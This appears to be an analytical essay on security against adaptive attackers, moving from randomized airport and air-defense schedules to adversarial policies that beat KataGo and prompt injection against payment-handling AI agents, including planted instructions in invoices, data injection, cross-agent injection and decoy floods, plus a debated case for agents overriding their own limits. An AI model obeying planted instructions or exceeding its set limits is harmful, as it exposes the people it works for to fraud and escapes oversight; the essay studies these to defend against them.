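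The result often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as missile forces usually do. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a defender has one guard for three sites, and the attacker hits two of them. The defender loses 11 from an attack on the first site, or 10 if the guard is there. An attack on either of the other sites loses the defender 3, or nothing if the guard is there. The attacker also prefers the first site, but would switch to the other two if the guard were at the first more than two-thirds of the time.

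If the attacker can see the odds, the defender should guard the first site just often enough to cause that switch, and will lose about 5 on average. If the attacker can't see them, guarding the first site deters nobody and saves only 1, so the guard should divide its time between the other two. The attacker then hits the first site every time, and the defender loses 12.5, more than twice as much as without secrecy. A commander who doesn't know whether the attacker can see the odds therefore can't choose one set that is right in both cases.

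### Checking a secret draw

A random schedule is harder to audit than a fixed one, which an auditor can easily check against what the police did. Officers who leave a road open as a favor can say that the draw came out that way. Suppose they use a combination on 60% of days instead of the 70% the rule calls for. An auditor using a standard statistical test on the daily schedules alone would need about four and a half months of them to have an 80% chance of noticing.

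Cryptography offers a much faster check. *Accountable Algorithms* (2012), a blog post from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, explains it using the example of an airport that searches 5% of passengers at random. The check relies on a cryptographic commitment, which, like a sealed envelope, hides a value and prevents its owner from changing it later.

1. Before the checkpoint opens, officials choose a secret number and publish a commitment to it.
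2. They then roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number. The sum is the key for the day.
3. When a passenger arrives, a public formula combines the key with the passenger's name and returns "search" or "don't search".
4. At the end of the day, officials reveal the secret number. Any passenger can now compute the key, run the formula and check the decision.

The secret number keeps passengers from predicting a search, and the dice keep officials from choosing a key that spares their friends. The method works only after the fact, but one wrong decision is enough to expose cheating.

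Someone could still probe this system by walking through once without a weapon and, if nobody searches them, returning with one. Princeton CITP suggests always searching people on their second visit of the day, or including the time in the formula. An air defense would need a similar precaution, because an enemy could use a cheap drone to discover the result of that night's draw and then attack while that result still applied.

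A companion post, Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, adds a secret list of people whom officials always search. Passengers can verify that officials treated them correctly without learning whether they were on the list or chosen at random. The same approach could probably cover a checkpoint that police add because of a tip. An auditor could then confirm that police had recorded the checkpoint beforehand without learning who gave the tip.

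For an air defense battery, the crew would seal the engagement policy and a secret number before the attack, and an inspector would supply a random number in place of the dice. The battery would also have to seal its radar tracks as it recorded them. An inspector could later rerun the software on those tracks and check whether it made the same choices. The crew would need to keep a copy of the secret number elsewhere, because the enemy might destroy the battery, and a crew with something to hide might claim to have lost the number.

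A successful replay proves only that the software followed its rules. It does not show that the odds were sensible or fair. If the Patriot's software correctly applied a bad rule in 2003, a replay would not have revealed the mistake that killed the Tornado's crew.

### Whether random patrols deter anyone

ARMOR's developers compared it with a program that chose each option with equal probability. In their model, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six teams assigned by the other program. With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR was bound to score higher, because the developers scored both programs with the payoffs that ARMOR optimizes. Its better score with half as many teams is more impressive, but still depends on those payoffs being about right. In one test of this, the developers quadrupled the harm to the police from a successful attack, and the best probabilities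 for choosing each option hardly changed.

The researchers also paid volunteers to play a game called "pirates and treasure", in which the players tried to rob guarded sites. Assigning guards by ARMOR's odds worked better than giving every site equal odds in all versions of the game, including those where the players couldn't see the odds. This suggests that the method can work against opponents who aren't perfectly rational, although volunteers playing for small sums may behave differently from terrorists.

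The evidence from the airport itself is much weaker. In January 2009, police found guns in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints and made five arrests. One car held 22 guns. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging and write that the checkpoints seemed to be catching potential attackers at a high rate. But they don't know how many weapons got past, and many people who carry a gun in their car have no plans to attack an airport. The police had also received a bigger budget and were running several checkpoints instead of one, which would have produced more arrests under any schedule. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that the arrests did not come from a controlled experiment.

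Arrests are also a poor measure of deterrence. They should fall if ARMOR scared attackers away, but they would also fall if attackers had learned to avoid the checkpoints. Measuring deterrence directly would require counting the attacks that people abandoned because of the patrols, which Taylor and colleagues consider generally impossible. The police could have switched ARMOR off on random days and compared the results, but Taylor and colleagues considered this impractical at best and unethical at worst.

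Senior police officers praised the program, and a team of Israeli security experts called it a key part of the airport's defenses. Other agencies adopted the approach too. The Federal Air Marshal Service used a program called IRIS to assign marshals to flights, and by 2011 the Transportation Security Administration was testing another, GUARDS, for possible use at more than 400 airports. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) mentions a fourth, PROTECT, for patrols in the port of Boston. Security officials evidently found the schedules useful, but they could count abandoned attacks no better than the developers could.

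ARMOR was very probably an improvement on a repeating list, because it removed a weakness that anyone could exploit by recording the patrols. It is unknown how many attacks it prevented, if any. Even if it deterred attackers, they might only have gone somewhere else. Taylor and colleagues count that as a success, since the program's job was to protect LAX. A government that defends a whole country can't count it as a success if the missiles hit a different town instead.

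### A lottery over whose town to defend

Suppose a country has ten equally important towns and four batteries, each of which can stop everything aimed at one town. The batteries take a day to move, so the commander has to place them before an attack. The table shows how many towns the enemy hits on average when it knows a fixed assignment and when the commander secretly draws the four towns to defend each night.

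| Towns attacked | Hit if the assignment is fixed and known | Hit if the draw is secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 |

The draw saves the most extra towns when the enemy attacks six, because under a fixed assignment the enemy could choose exactly the six that have no battery. If the enemy attacks all ten, the draw saves no extra towns. Randomness can make a defense harder to exploit, but it adds no interceptors, so it can't reduce overload. It would have done little for the batteries near Gaza on October 7, which faced more rockets than they could stop.

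People in the towns might reject random scheduling even when it works. Random checkpoints on an airport's roads protect everyone inside, but a random schedule for air defense batteries determines which towns are protected each night. Families who lose a child on a night when their town is undefended are unlikely to be comforted by a lower average death toll.

But a fixed assignment also leaves the same six towns undefended every night. When a government can't protect everyone and has no good reason to prefer some people over others, a lottery at least gives them all the same chance. The United States used one in 1969 to decide which young men to draft for the Vietnam War. An auditable draw would also let officials prove they had not favored the prime minister's hometown.

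That argument is weaker when the towns have different odds. In the earlier two-target example, the best odds of defending the larger target are its value divided by the sum of the two values. If a government announced that it would defend one town three nights in four and its neighbor one night in four, residents of the second town could work out that officials valued it a third as much as the first. A fixed assignment also favors some towns, but it doesn't show by how much. Officials might want to hide the odds for this reason alone, even if publishing them wouldn't weaken the defense.

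The result of the random draw also has to stay secret, which is harder with air defense batteries than with checkpoints. Police can move a checkpoint within hours, but a battery is large, and Israeli drones found Syrian batteries with little trouble in 1982.

Randomness is easier to justify when the choice doesn't single out a town and the enemy can't see it in advance. A commander could randomly choose when a radar switches on, or which of several hidden sites around the same city a battery moves to next. The rules that protect friendly aircraft should stay fixed.

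## A superhuman Go program beaten by an attacker trained against it

The police in Los Angeles could publish their odds because nobody could predict each day's draw. A neural network's policy is unreadable, because its behavior depends on millions of learned numbers. But experiments on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, suggest that being unreadable gives a policy little protection against an attacker who can practice.

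In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo learned from about 57 million games against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches ahead from the most promising moves. Anyone can download KataGo, but the numbers in its network can't be turned into rules for predicting how it will play.

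### Practice against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program by playing it repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The attacker could enter any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but it could not see the network's weights and could make only legal moves. It used KataGo's network to predict replies when it looked ahead.

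The attack that needed the least computing took about 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left stones scattered in territory that KataGo was about to win, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the match's scoring rules, which KataGo had also trained on, KataGo did not score that territory because of the leftover stones. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search.

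The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker lost every game. But the rule also stopped KataGo from passing in positions where passing was the right choice because any move would lose stones, and another attacker learned to steer games into those positions.

Training against the patched KataGo also produced a much stronger attacker. The training took about a million practice games and 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The table shows how often this attacker beat the unpatched KataGo. A visit is roughly one position that KataGo examines before choosing a move.

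| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More search clearly helped, but when the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost, it still chose a losing move every time.

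### A ring of stones

The attacker wins by building a small group of stones, letting KataGo form a ring around it, and then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually has many chances to escape, for example by capturing the small group in the middle, which even an amateur would see. Yet KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

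Apart from this trick, the attacker is bad at Go. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked as a novice. Amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals.

These results give a rough lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. A perfect player who took black and white equally often would lose at most half of its games. KataGo lost 97% at 4,096 visits, 47 percentage points more. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, because no computer can play Go perfectly. But amateurs can beat the same attacker, so most of the gap is hard to attribute to overload.

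A perfect Go player would also not need secrecy. Both players see the whole board and move in turn, so a perfect player could announce its answer to every possible move in advance and still win every game that was winnable from the start. KataGo was vulnerable because it repeatedly made serious mistakes in the same kind of position. Its moves vary a little because its search is partly random, but nobody chose that randomness to cover the weakness, whereas ARMOR's designers chose their odds deliberately.

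With the same trick, the attacker sometimes beat two other superhuman programs it had never practiced against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

People did much better once they understood the idea. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a KataGo program run by a stranger in 14 games out of 15, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Golaxy and FineArt among the other programs the trick defeats, even though neither program's code is public.

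### Three attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the new version for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

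Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested later versions of this defense and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* First, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds so that KataGo faced a series of new attacks, accepting that it might get worse at ordinary Go. Second, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design, which processes the board in small patches. The table compares attackers trained against each defense when the defending program used 65,536 visits.

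| Defense | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers still used rings. The shapes differed in ways that hardly matter to a human, but KataGo's training on some rings did not prepare it well for others. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take stones back because of a rule against repeating positions. The trick beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

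The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the most successful attacker had used 26% as much computing as the program it was attacking, compared with 14% for the original attack. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The vision transformer's result looks worst, although its attacker started from the original one, which had taken about four times as much computing as the transformer program.

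The original attacker occasionally beat the transformer program without new training, so KataGo's type of network can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against itself. If the program misjudges rings, its opponent has the same blind spot and rarely exploits the mistake.

### Later work on Go and other games

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's chance of success fell from 70% with a conventional network to 24% with the combined one. The combined network resists a known attack better, but the test did not include an attacker trained against it, and the other defenses failed against attackers trained against them.

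In August 2026 AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, announced that it had switched to KataGo's new transformer network, which it found significantly stronger. Nobody seems to have published a test of that network against a newly trained attacker. The earlier transformer was still vulnerable, so it would be surprising if the new design alone had removed the weakness.

A human also beat KataGo in July 2026, but apparently without the ring trick. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game and won the next two, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. After his loss, Shin chose an opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The match is weak evidence about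 KataGo's blind spots, but it shows a strong player finding a better plan after a single defeat.

Tseng and colleagues had hoped that Go programs might become safer by training against many different opponents instead of copies of themselves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods of this kind in another two-player game. Programs trained this way were generally harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but an attacker that practiced against a frozen copy of its target eventually beat every program more than half the time.

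Finding weaknesses may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where a trained program plays badly and doesn't require training an attacker first. It still has to run the program being tested, so it helps most when an attacker has a copy.

### How far this applies to air defense

An enemy that can't read a battery's software could in principle learn to beat it by practice, as the Go attacker did, but nobody gets a million practice games against a real air defense. At the rate Russia launched drones at Ukraine in May 2026, a million launches would take 11 years, and even the cheapest decoys would cost $2 billion. The enemy would also learn less from each launch than from a game of Go, where the attacker sees every reply and always learns who won.

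The defender can also change the software between attacks. Suppose a defense has one serious flaw, and each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it. If the defense never changes, the attacker finds the flaw after 1,000 trials on average and can use it from then on. Suppose instead that the defender updates the software after every 200 trials, and each update closes the flaw but opens another that is just as hard to find. The attacker knows a working flaw for only about 9% of the trials. With an update every 10,000 trials, the figure is 90%.

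KataGo's history supports part of this argument. Attacks trained on an early version of KataGo failed against later ones, and the original ring attack stopped working within months of the first fix. The researchers got it working again only because they could practice against the fixed version. An enemy without that access could not have done so.

But KataGo's ring weakness survived about 17 months of training meant to remove it, so the example is wrong to assume that every update closes the old flaw. An air force may likewise change its list of defended places, or how many interceptors it fires at each missile, without fixing a fault in how the software classifies slow drones. A known flaw is also easier to exploit. The first attacker needed a million games to find the trick, but Pelrine could use it almost at once after seeing it, and against other programs too.

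An enemy might also practice away from the battlefield, using a captured battery, one bought from a country that uses the same type, or a good simulation as the frozen copy. The practice is more useful the more closely the copy matches the real system. The Go attacker won 97% of its games against the version it had practiced on, but about 5% against the two unfamiliar programs. A defender therefore has good reason to field different software from what it exports, and to replace the fielded software when a battery is captured.

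The defender can practice most easily, because it owns the software and needs only computing power to simulate attacks. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. A military could run that search itself and fix the weaknesses it finds before an enemy discovers them. Retraining did not make KataGo safe, because the next attacker could always practice against the improved version. An attacker would find that much harder to do with a missile battery than with KataGo or an AI agent that anyone can use online.

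## AI agents that act under fixed permissions

Suppose a company connects an AI agent to its mailbox and bank account so that it can find and pay invoices. The agent can use only listed tools, such as those for reading mail, looking up a supplier and making a payment, and it needs a person's approval to pay $500 or more. This is a bounded agent, an AI system that acts on its own only within written limits. Anyone can read the limits, and ordinary code enforces them, although the language model inside the agent is as unreadable as KataGo's network.

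An attacker can reach this company's agent without breaking in, because anyone can send the company mail. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a third party misleading a model by planting malicious instructions in the material it reads. An invoice might contain a line telling the agent to forward the company's mail to a stranger. The model receives its user's request and the attacker's text in a single stream. According to Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), nobody knows a reliable way to make the model follow the user's instructions and ignore the attacker's.

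An attacker can also send a false invoice that contains no instructions for the agent. The agent then does its normal job and pays a bill that the company doesn't owe.

### Filters and limits

The company can defend itself with two kinds of rule, filters and limits. A filter estimates whether an input is hostile. It might be a program that scans the mail, or the model's trained tendency to ignore planted instructions. A limit restricts what the agent can do, regardless of what it reads.

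An attacker who knows how a filter works has a large advantage, because they can rewrite a message until it passes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of these defenses. Iron Dome's filter also relies on a prediction, the rocket's impact point, but an attacker can't disguise where an unguided rocket will land the way they can disguise the purpose of a message.

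An attacker who knows nothing about the filter can still keep trying. If a filter misses one hostile message in 100 at random, 100 messages have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are less independent. VentureBeat reports a February 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, operated a computer through its screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 98% after 20. Some targets evidently resisted however often the attacker tried, but persistence still more than tripled the success rate.

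Knowing a limit helps much less. The attacker can go right up to it but can't get past it by choosing better words.

### A hundred false invoices

An attacker who learns that an agent pays any invoice under $500 can send a hundred false ones for $499 each and collect $49,900. The rule doesn't limit the number of invoices, so it doesn't limit the total loss.

Suppose the company adds a cap of $2,000 a day and publishes it. The agent pays four of the false invoices, for $1,996, and stops. Publishing the cap doesn't increase the company's loss in this case, since an attacker who sent all hundred invoices without knowing about the cap would also get four paid. Knowing the $500 threshold helps an attacker more, because invoices from an attacker who guessed $600 would go to a person.

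A patient attacker could still collect the whole $49,900 in 25 days, so the company also needs a way to detect the fraud. It could have a person check one invoice in ten, chosen at random, before the agent pays it. If the reviewer recognizes every false invoice they check, the chance that the agent pays all hundred is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. On average, it pays nine, worth $4,491, before the first is caught. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the false invoices they check, the chance rises to about 6 in 1,000 and the average loss to about $9,425.

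The cap also gives the reviewer time. If the company checks payments every Friday, after they are made, an attacker facing no cap can send all hundred invoices on Monday and collect the full $49,900 before anyone looks. With the cap, five days of payments total at most $10,000. The company can also announce the review rate if it keeps each draw secret, and an auditor could confirm that the draws were honest using the cryptographic commitments described for airport searches.

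False invoices can use up the agent's $2,000 daily cap and leave real suppliers unpaid, much as a first wave of missiles can use up a battery's interceptors. The company could reserve part of the cap for suppliers it already knows, or let the agent pay only accounts that a person has approved. Requiring approval would stop most invoices from strangers, but new suppliers would have to wait.

### How CaMeL works

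The best-known design that relies on limits is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues. Willison explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a meeting reminder.

1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets the address and sends the reminder.
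2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its origin. It marks the address as untrusted because it came from an email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the address isn't one the user trusts, it asks the user.

The privileged model writes the program before any model reads the email, so an instruction hidden in the email can't add a step. At worst, it can change the address. Willison proposed a similar pair of models in 2023, but without the tags, so an attacker could have swapped the address undetected.

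CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on secrecy, because an attacker who has read all of its code still can't add a step to the program. The silo defenses, by contrast, relied on a secret assignment, and the airport police relied on a secret draw.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. Four papers reran CaMeL on AgentDojo or a variant of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used teams of agents that each ran CaMeL with its security policies turned off, so that only the fixed program protected them. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) used 15 mostly small models that anyone can download. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with a rival design, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL only on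 the banking tasks.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.2% (12.9% without CaMeL) | 21.6 points fewer than without CaMeL, on a separate benchmark |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.14% (16.7% without) | 24.9% (59.4% without) |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, policies on | None in the completed runs | 37.5% (67–71% with policies off) |

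CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in all four tests, but agents completed far fewer tasks with it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) says the original paper reported that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Later figures are lower, partly because small models often wrote programs that wouldn't run. One small model failed this way in 68% of Xu and colleagues' trials. The two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested lost only 13.4 points, which suggests that the loss shrinks as models improve.

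But that smaller loss was measured with the policies off. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, turning them on cut task completion from 67% to 37.5% for GPT-5.2, a capable OpenAI model, so better models may not remove the loss caused by the policies. CaMeL also needs more computing. On the median AgentDojo task, it processed about 2.8 times as much input text as an undefended agent and produced 2.7 times as much output, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

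Other designs are slightly less secure but much more useful. SecureClaw let through 4 of the 629 attacks and completed 60.8% of the ordinary tasks, twice as many as CaMeL. But these attacks came from a fixed list, and an attacker who studied SecureClaw might succeed more often.

### Paying what a document says

The policies limit agents so much because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on what a stranger wrote. In one AgentDojo task, for example, the agent reads a bill in a text file and pays it. AgentDojo also includes an attack that replaces the file's contents with the attacker's own payment request. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that CaMeL's developers exclude this case from the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

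The same paper introduces an agent called Randori, which can decide to trust a particular piece of outside data. It makes that decision while writing its program, before it reads anything an attacker could have altered. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded, and both used the replaced bill. Without the ability to trust outside data, Randori could block that attack, but it couldn't pay real bills from a file either.

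Tracking where an invoice came from can't show whether the company owes the money. Someone has to compare the invoice with a record the attacker can't write to, such as a purchase order.

CapLite, the design that Xu and colleagues propose, is stricter. Its code allows a payment only if the user's request states the recipient and the amount, as in "pay Acme $499", or the user confirms them. A request to "pay this month's invoices" therefore leads to questions. In tests, none of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than CaMeL did on the same models. The tests counted every such question as a failure, so they somewhat understate how useful CapLite would be with a person there to answer.

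Something other than the agent also has to set the limits. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defense in which the agent's model writes the permissions for each task, and attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models. In the two model families they compared by size, more attacks got through on the larger models. CaMeL's model also once gave itself far too much freedom. When told to follow a file's instructions precisely, it wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and an attacker could use any of them when the policies were off.

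Limits that work on a single agent may fail in a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third gave them both orders. Text planted in the database counted as data for the first agent, but the third included it in an order to the messaging agent, which then emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Every attack that succeeded against the CaMeL defense in their main test crossed between agents in this way. When they made agents send instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded.

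Attackers can also plant false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks worked up to half the time against defenses that stopped nearly all planted instructions.

### What the AI companies say

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. The following March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argued that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists use on people, and that input-screening programs usually miss them. It therefore recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it gives the worker rules and uses software to cap refunds.

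Anthropic's models have become much better at resisting planted instructions. In August 2025, such instructions succeeded against the company's browser agent in 23.6% of tests. New safeguards cut the rate to 11.2%, which Willison (2025) still called catastrophic. A year later, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against an earlier model. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of their attacks without CaMeL, though they warn that stronger attacks designed for the model might work.

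Attackers who adapt their methods can get past AI agents' defenses. In a public competition that Gray Swan reported in March, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), all 13 were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Those models are now out of date, and the newest would probably do better. But even a 0.5% rate, or about one in 200 attempts, is high for an agent that many people attack.

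Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports mixed results. Anthropic calls the model its most robust so far on an external prompt injection benchmark, and finds it less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. But it is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify. A company using such a model would do better to write down the model's limits and enforce them in code than to rely on the model to reject a stranger's claim to be the finance director.

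### The argument for discretion

A critic might argue that bounded agents will lose to adaptive opponents, because fixed limits are predictable and adaptive opponents can exploit anything predictable. On this view, companies must give agents discretion, meaning the freedom to set aside their limits when they judge that they should.

The second step is true of filters but mostly false of limits. An attacker who knows about the $2,000 cap can take up to $2,000 a day, but that makes the cap exploitable only if another policy would lose less to an attacker who knew that policy equally well. Letting the agent exceed the cap probably wouldn't reduce the loss, because one convincing message could then empty the account.

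An agent that uses discretion is also more predictable than it sounds. Its judgment is a learned policy, and an attacker with access to the same model can practice against it in private, as the Go attacker did against KataGo. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a person, but says using one isn't always feasible or affordable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also advises users to give agents explicit instructions instead of telling them to take whatever action is needed.

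The better argument for discretion is that limits stop agents from doing useful work. If limits prevent an agent from completing 13 of every 100 tasks, and each task is worth $10, removing them gains $130 per 100 tasks. If attackers target one task in 1,000 and 2% of attacks succeed, removing the limits pays off as long as a successful attack costs less than $65,000. An attack on an agent that sorts photos would cost less than that, so discretion is the better choice for that agent.

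But the number of attacks depends on how profitable they are for attackers. If a company removes the limits and attackers notice and plant an attack in every task, the change pays off only when a successful attack costs the company less than $65. A company that looks only at past attacks will overestimate how much discretion it should give its agents.

An agent can also have discretion to refuse a payment or ask a person about it, but not to exceed the cap. If it recognizes 98% of false invoices, it pays two of every hundred on average, which costs the company $998. If an attacker finds wording that fools it every time, the company still loses at most $2,000 a day. An attacker might instead persuade the agent to refuse real bills, but a late payment is easier to fix than a stolen one.

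One-way discretion only partly satisfies the critic, because the right action is sometimes outside the agent's limits. For example, the agent may need to pay a $5,000 repair bill at midnight to keep a factory from flooding. If the bill exceeds its spending limit, it has to wake someone up. If nobody answers, the company bears the damage and should count it as a cost of the limit.

Willison (2026) still favors outside limits on agents that might attract attackers. In August he agreed with another security researcher that the only safe way to run such agents is in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and networks they can reach.

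### Many copies and few reviewers

A thousand companies might use the same agent with the same rules. An attacker who works out the $500 threshold at one company then knows it for all of them. If each company caps payments at $2,000 a day, the total loss could reach $2 million a day. The attacker could also send each company a single false invoice for $499. If the companies review one invoice in ten at random, about 900 of them would pay, losing a total of roughly $449,000, and none would see anything unusual in its own accounts.

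Giving the agents discretion would not stop attackers from exploiting predictable behavior, because copies of one model also share its weaknesses. Using different models helps only partly, since some attack strategies in the public competition worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Copies can also share what they learn. If the first reviewer to spot a false invoice could alert every company at once, and the invoices arrived one at a time, only about nine companies would pay before the alert, losing about $4,500 in total. The agent's supplier could also set a limit across all its customers, for example by holding payments to any new account that many of them start paying in the same week. Both measures require companies to share payment information, which some will refuse to do.

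CaMeL prompts the user for approval whenever its policy can't determine whether to allow an action, and Willison worries that users who get too many prompts will start approving everything. Tallam and Miller suggest requiring approval only for riskier actions, such as wire transfers, and letting the agent do harmless things, such as reading a calendar, without it.

An attacker can deliberately use up the reviewers' attention. Suppose the reviewers can carefully check ten invoices a day, and an attacker sends the hundred false invoices along with 400 harmless reminders and duplicates as decoys. If the reviewers pick ten of the 500 at random, they have about a one in ten chance of seeing none of the false ones, compared with 3 in 100,000 when they could check a tenth of everything.

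The company could tell the reviewers to work faster, but they would then miss more problems. It would do better to have the agent hold any payments beyond the number reviewers can properly sample. Real suppliers would wait longer when this happened, and some would complain, but the attacker would gain only a delay from the decoys.
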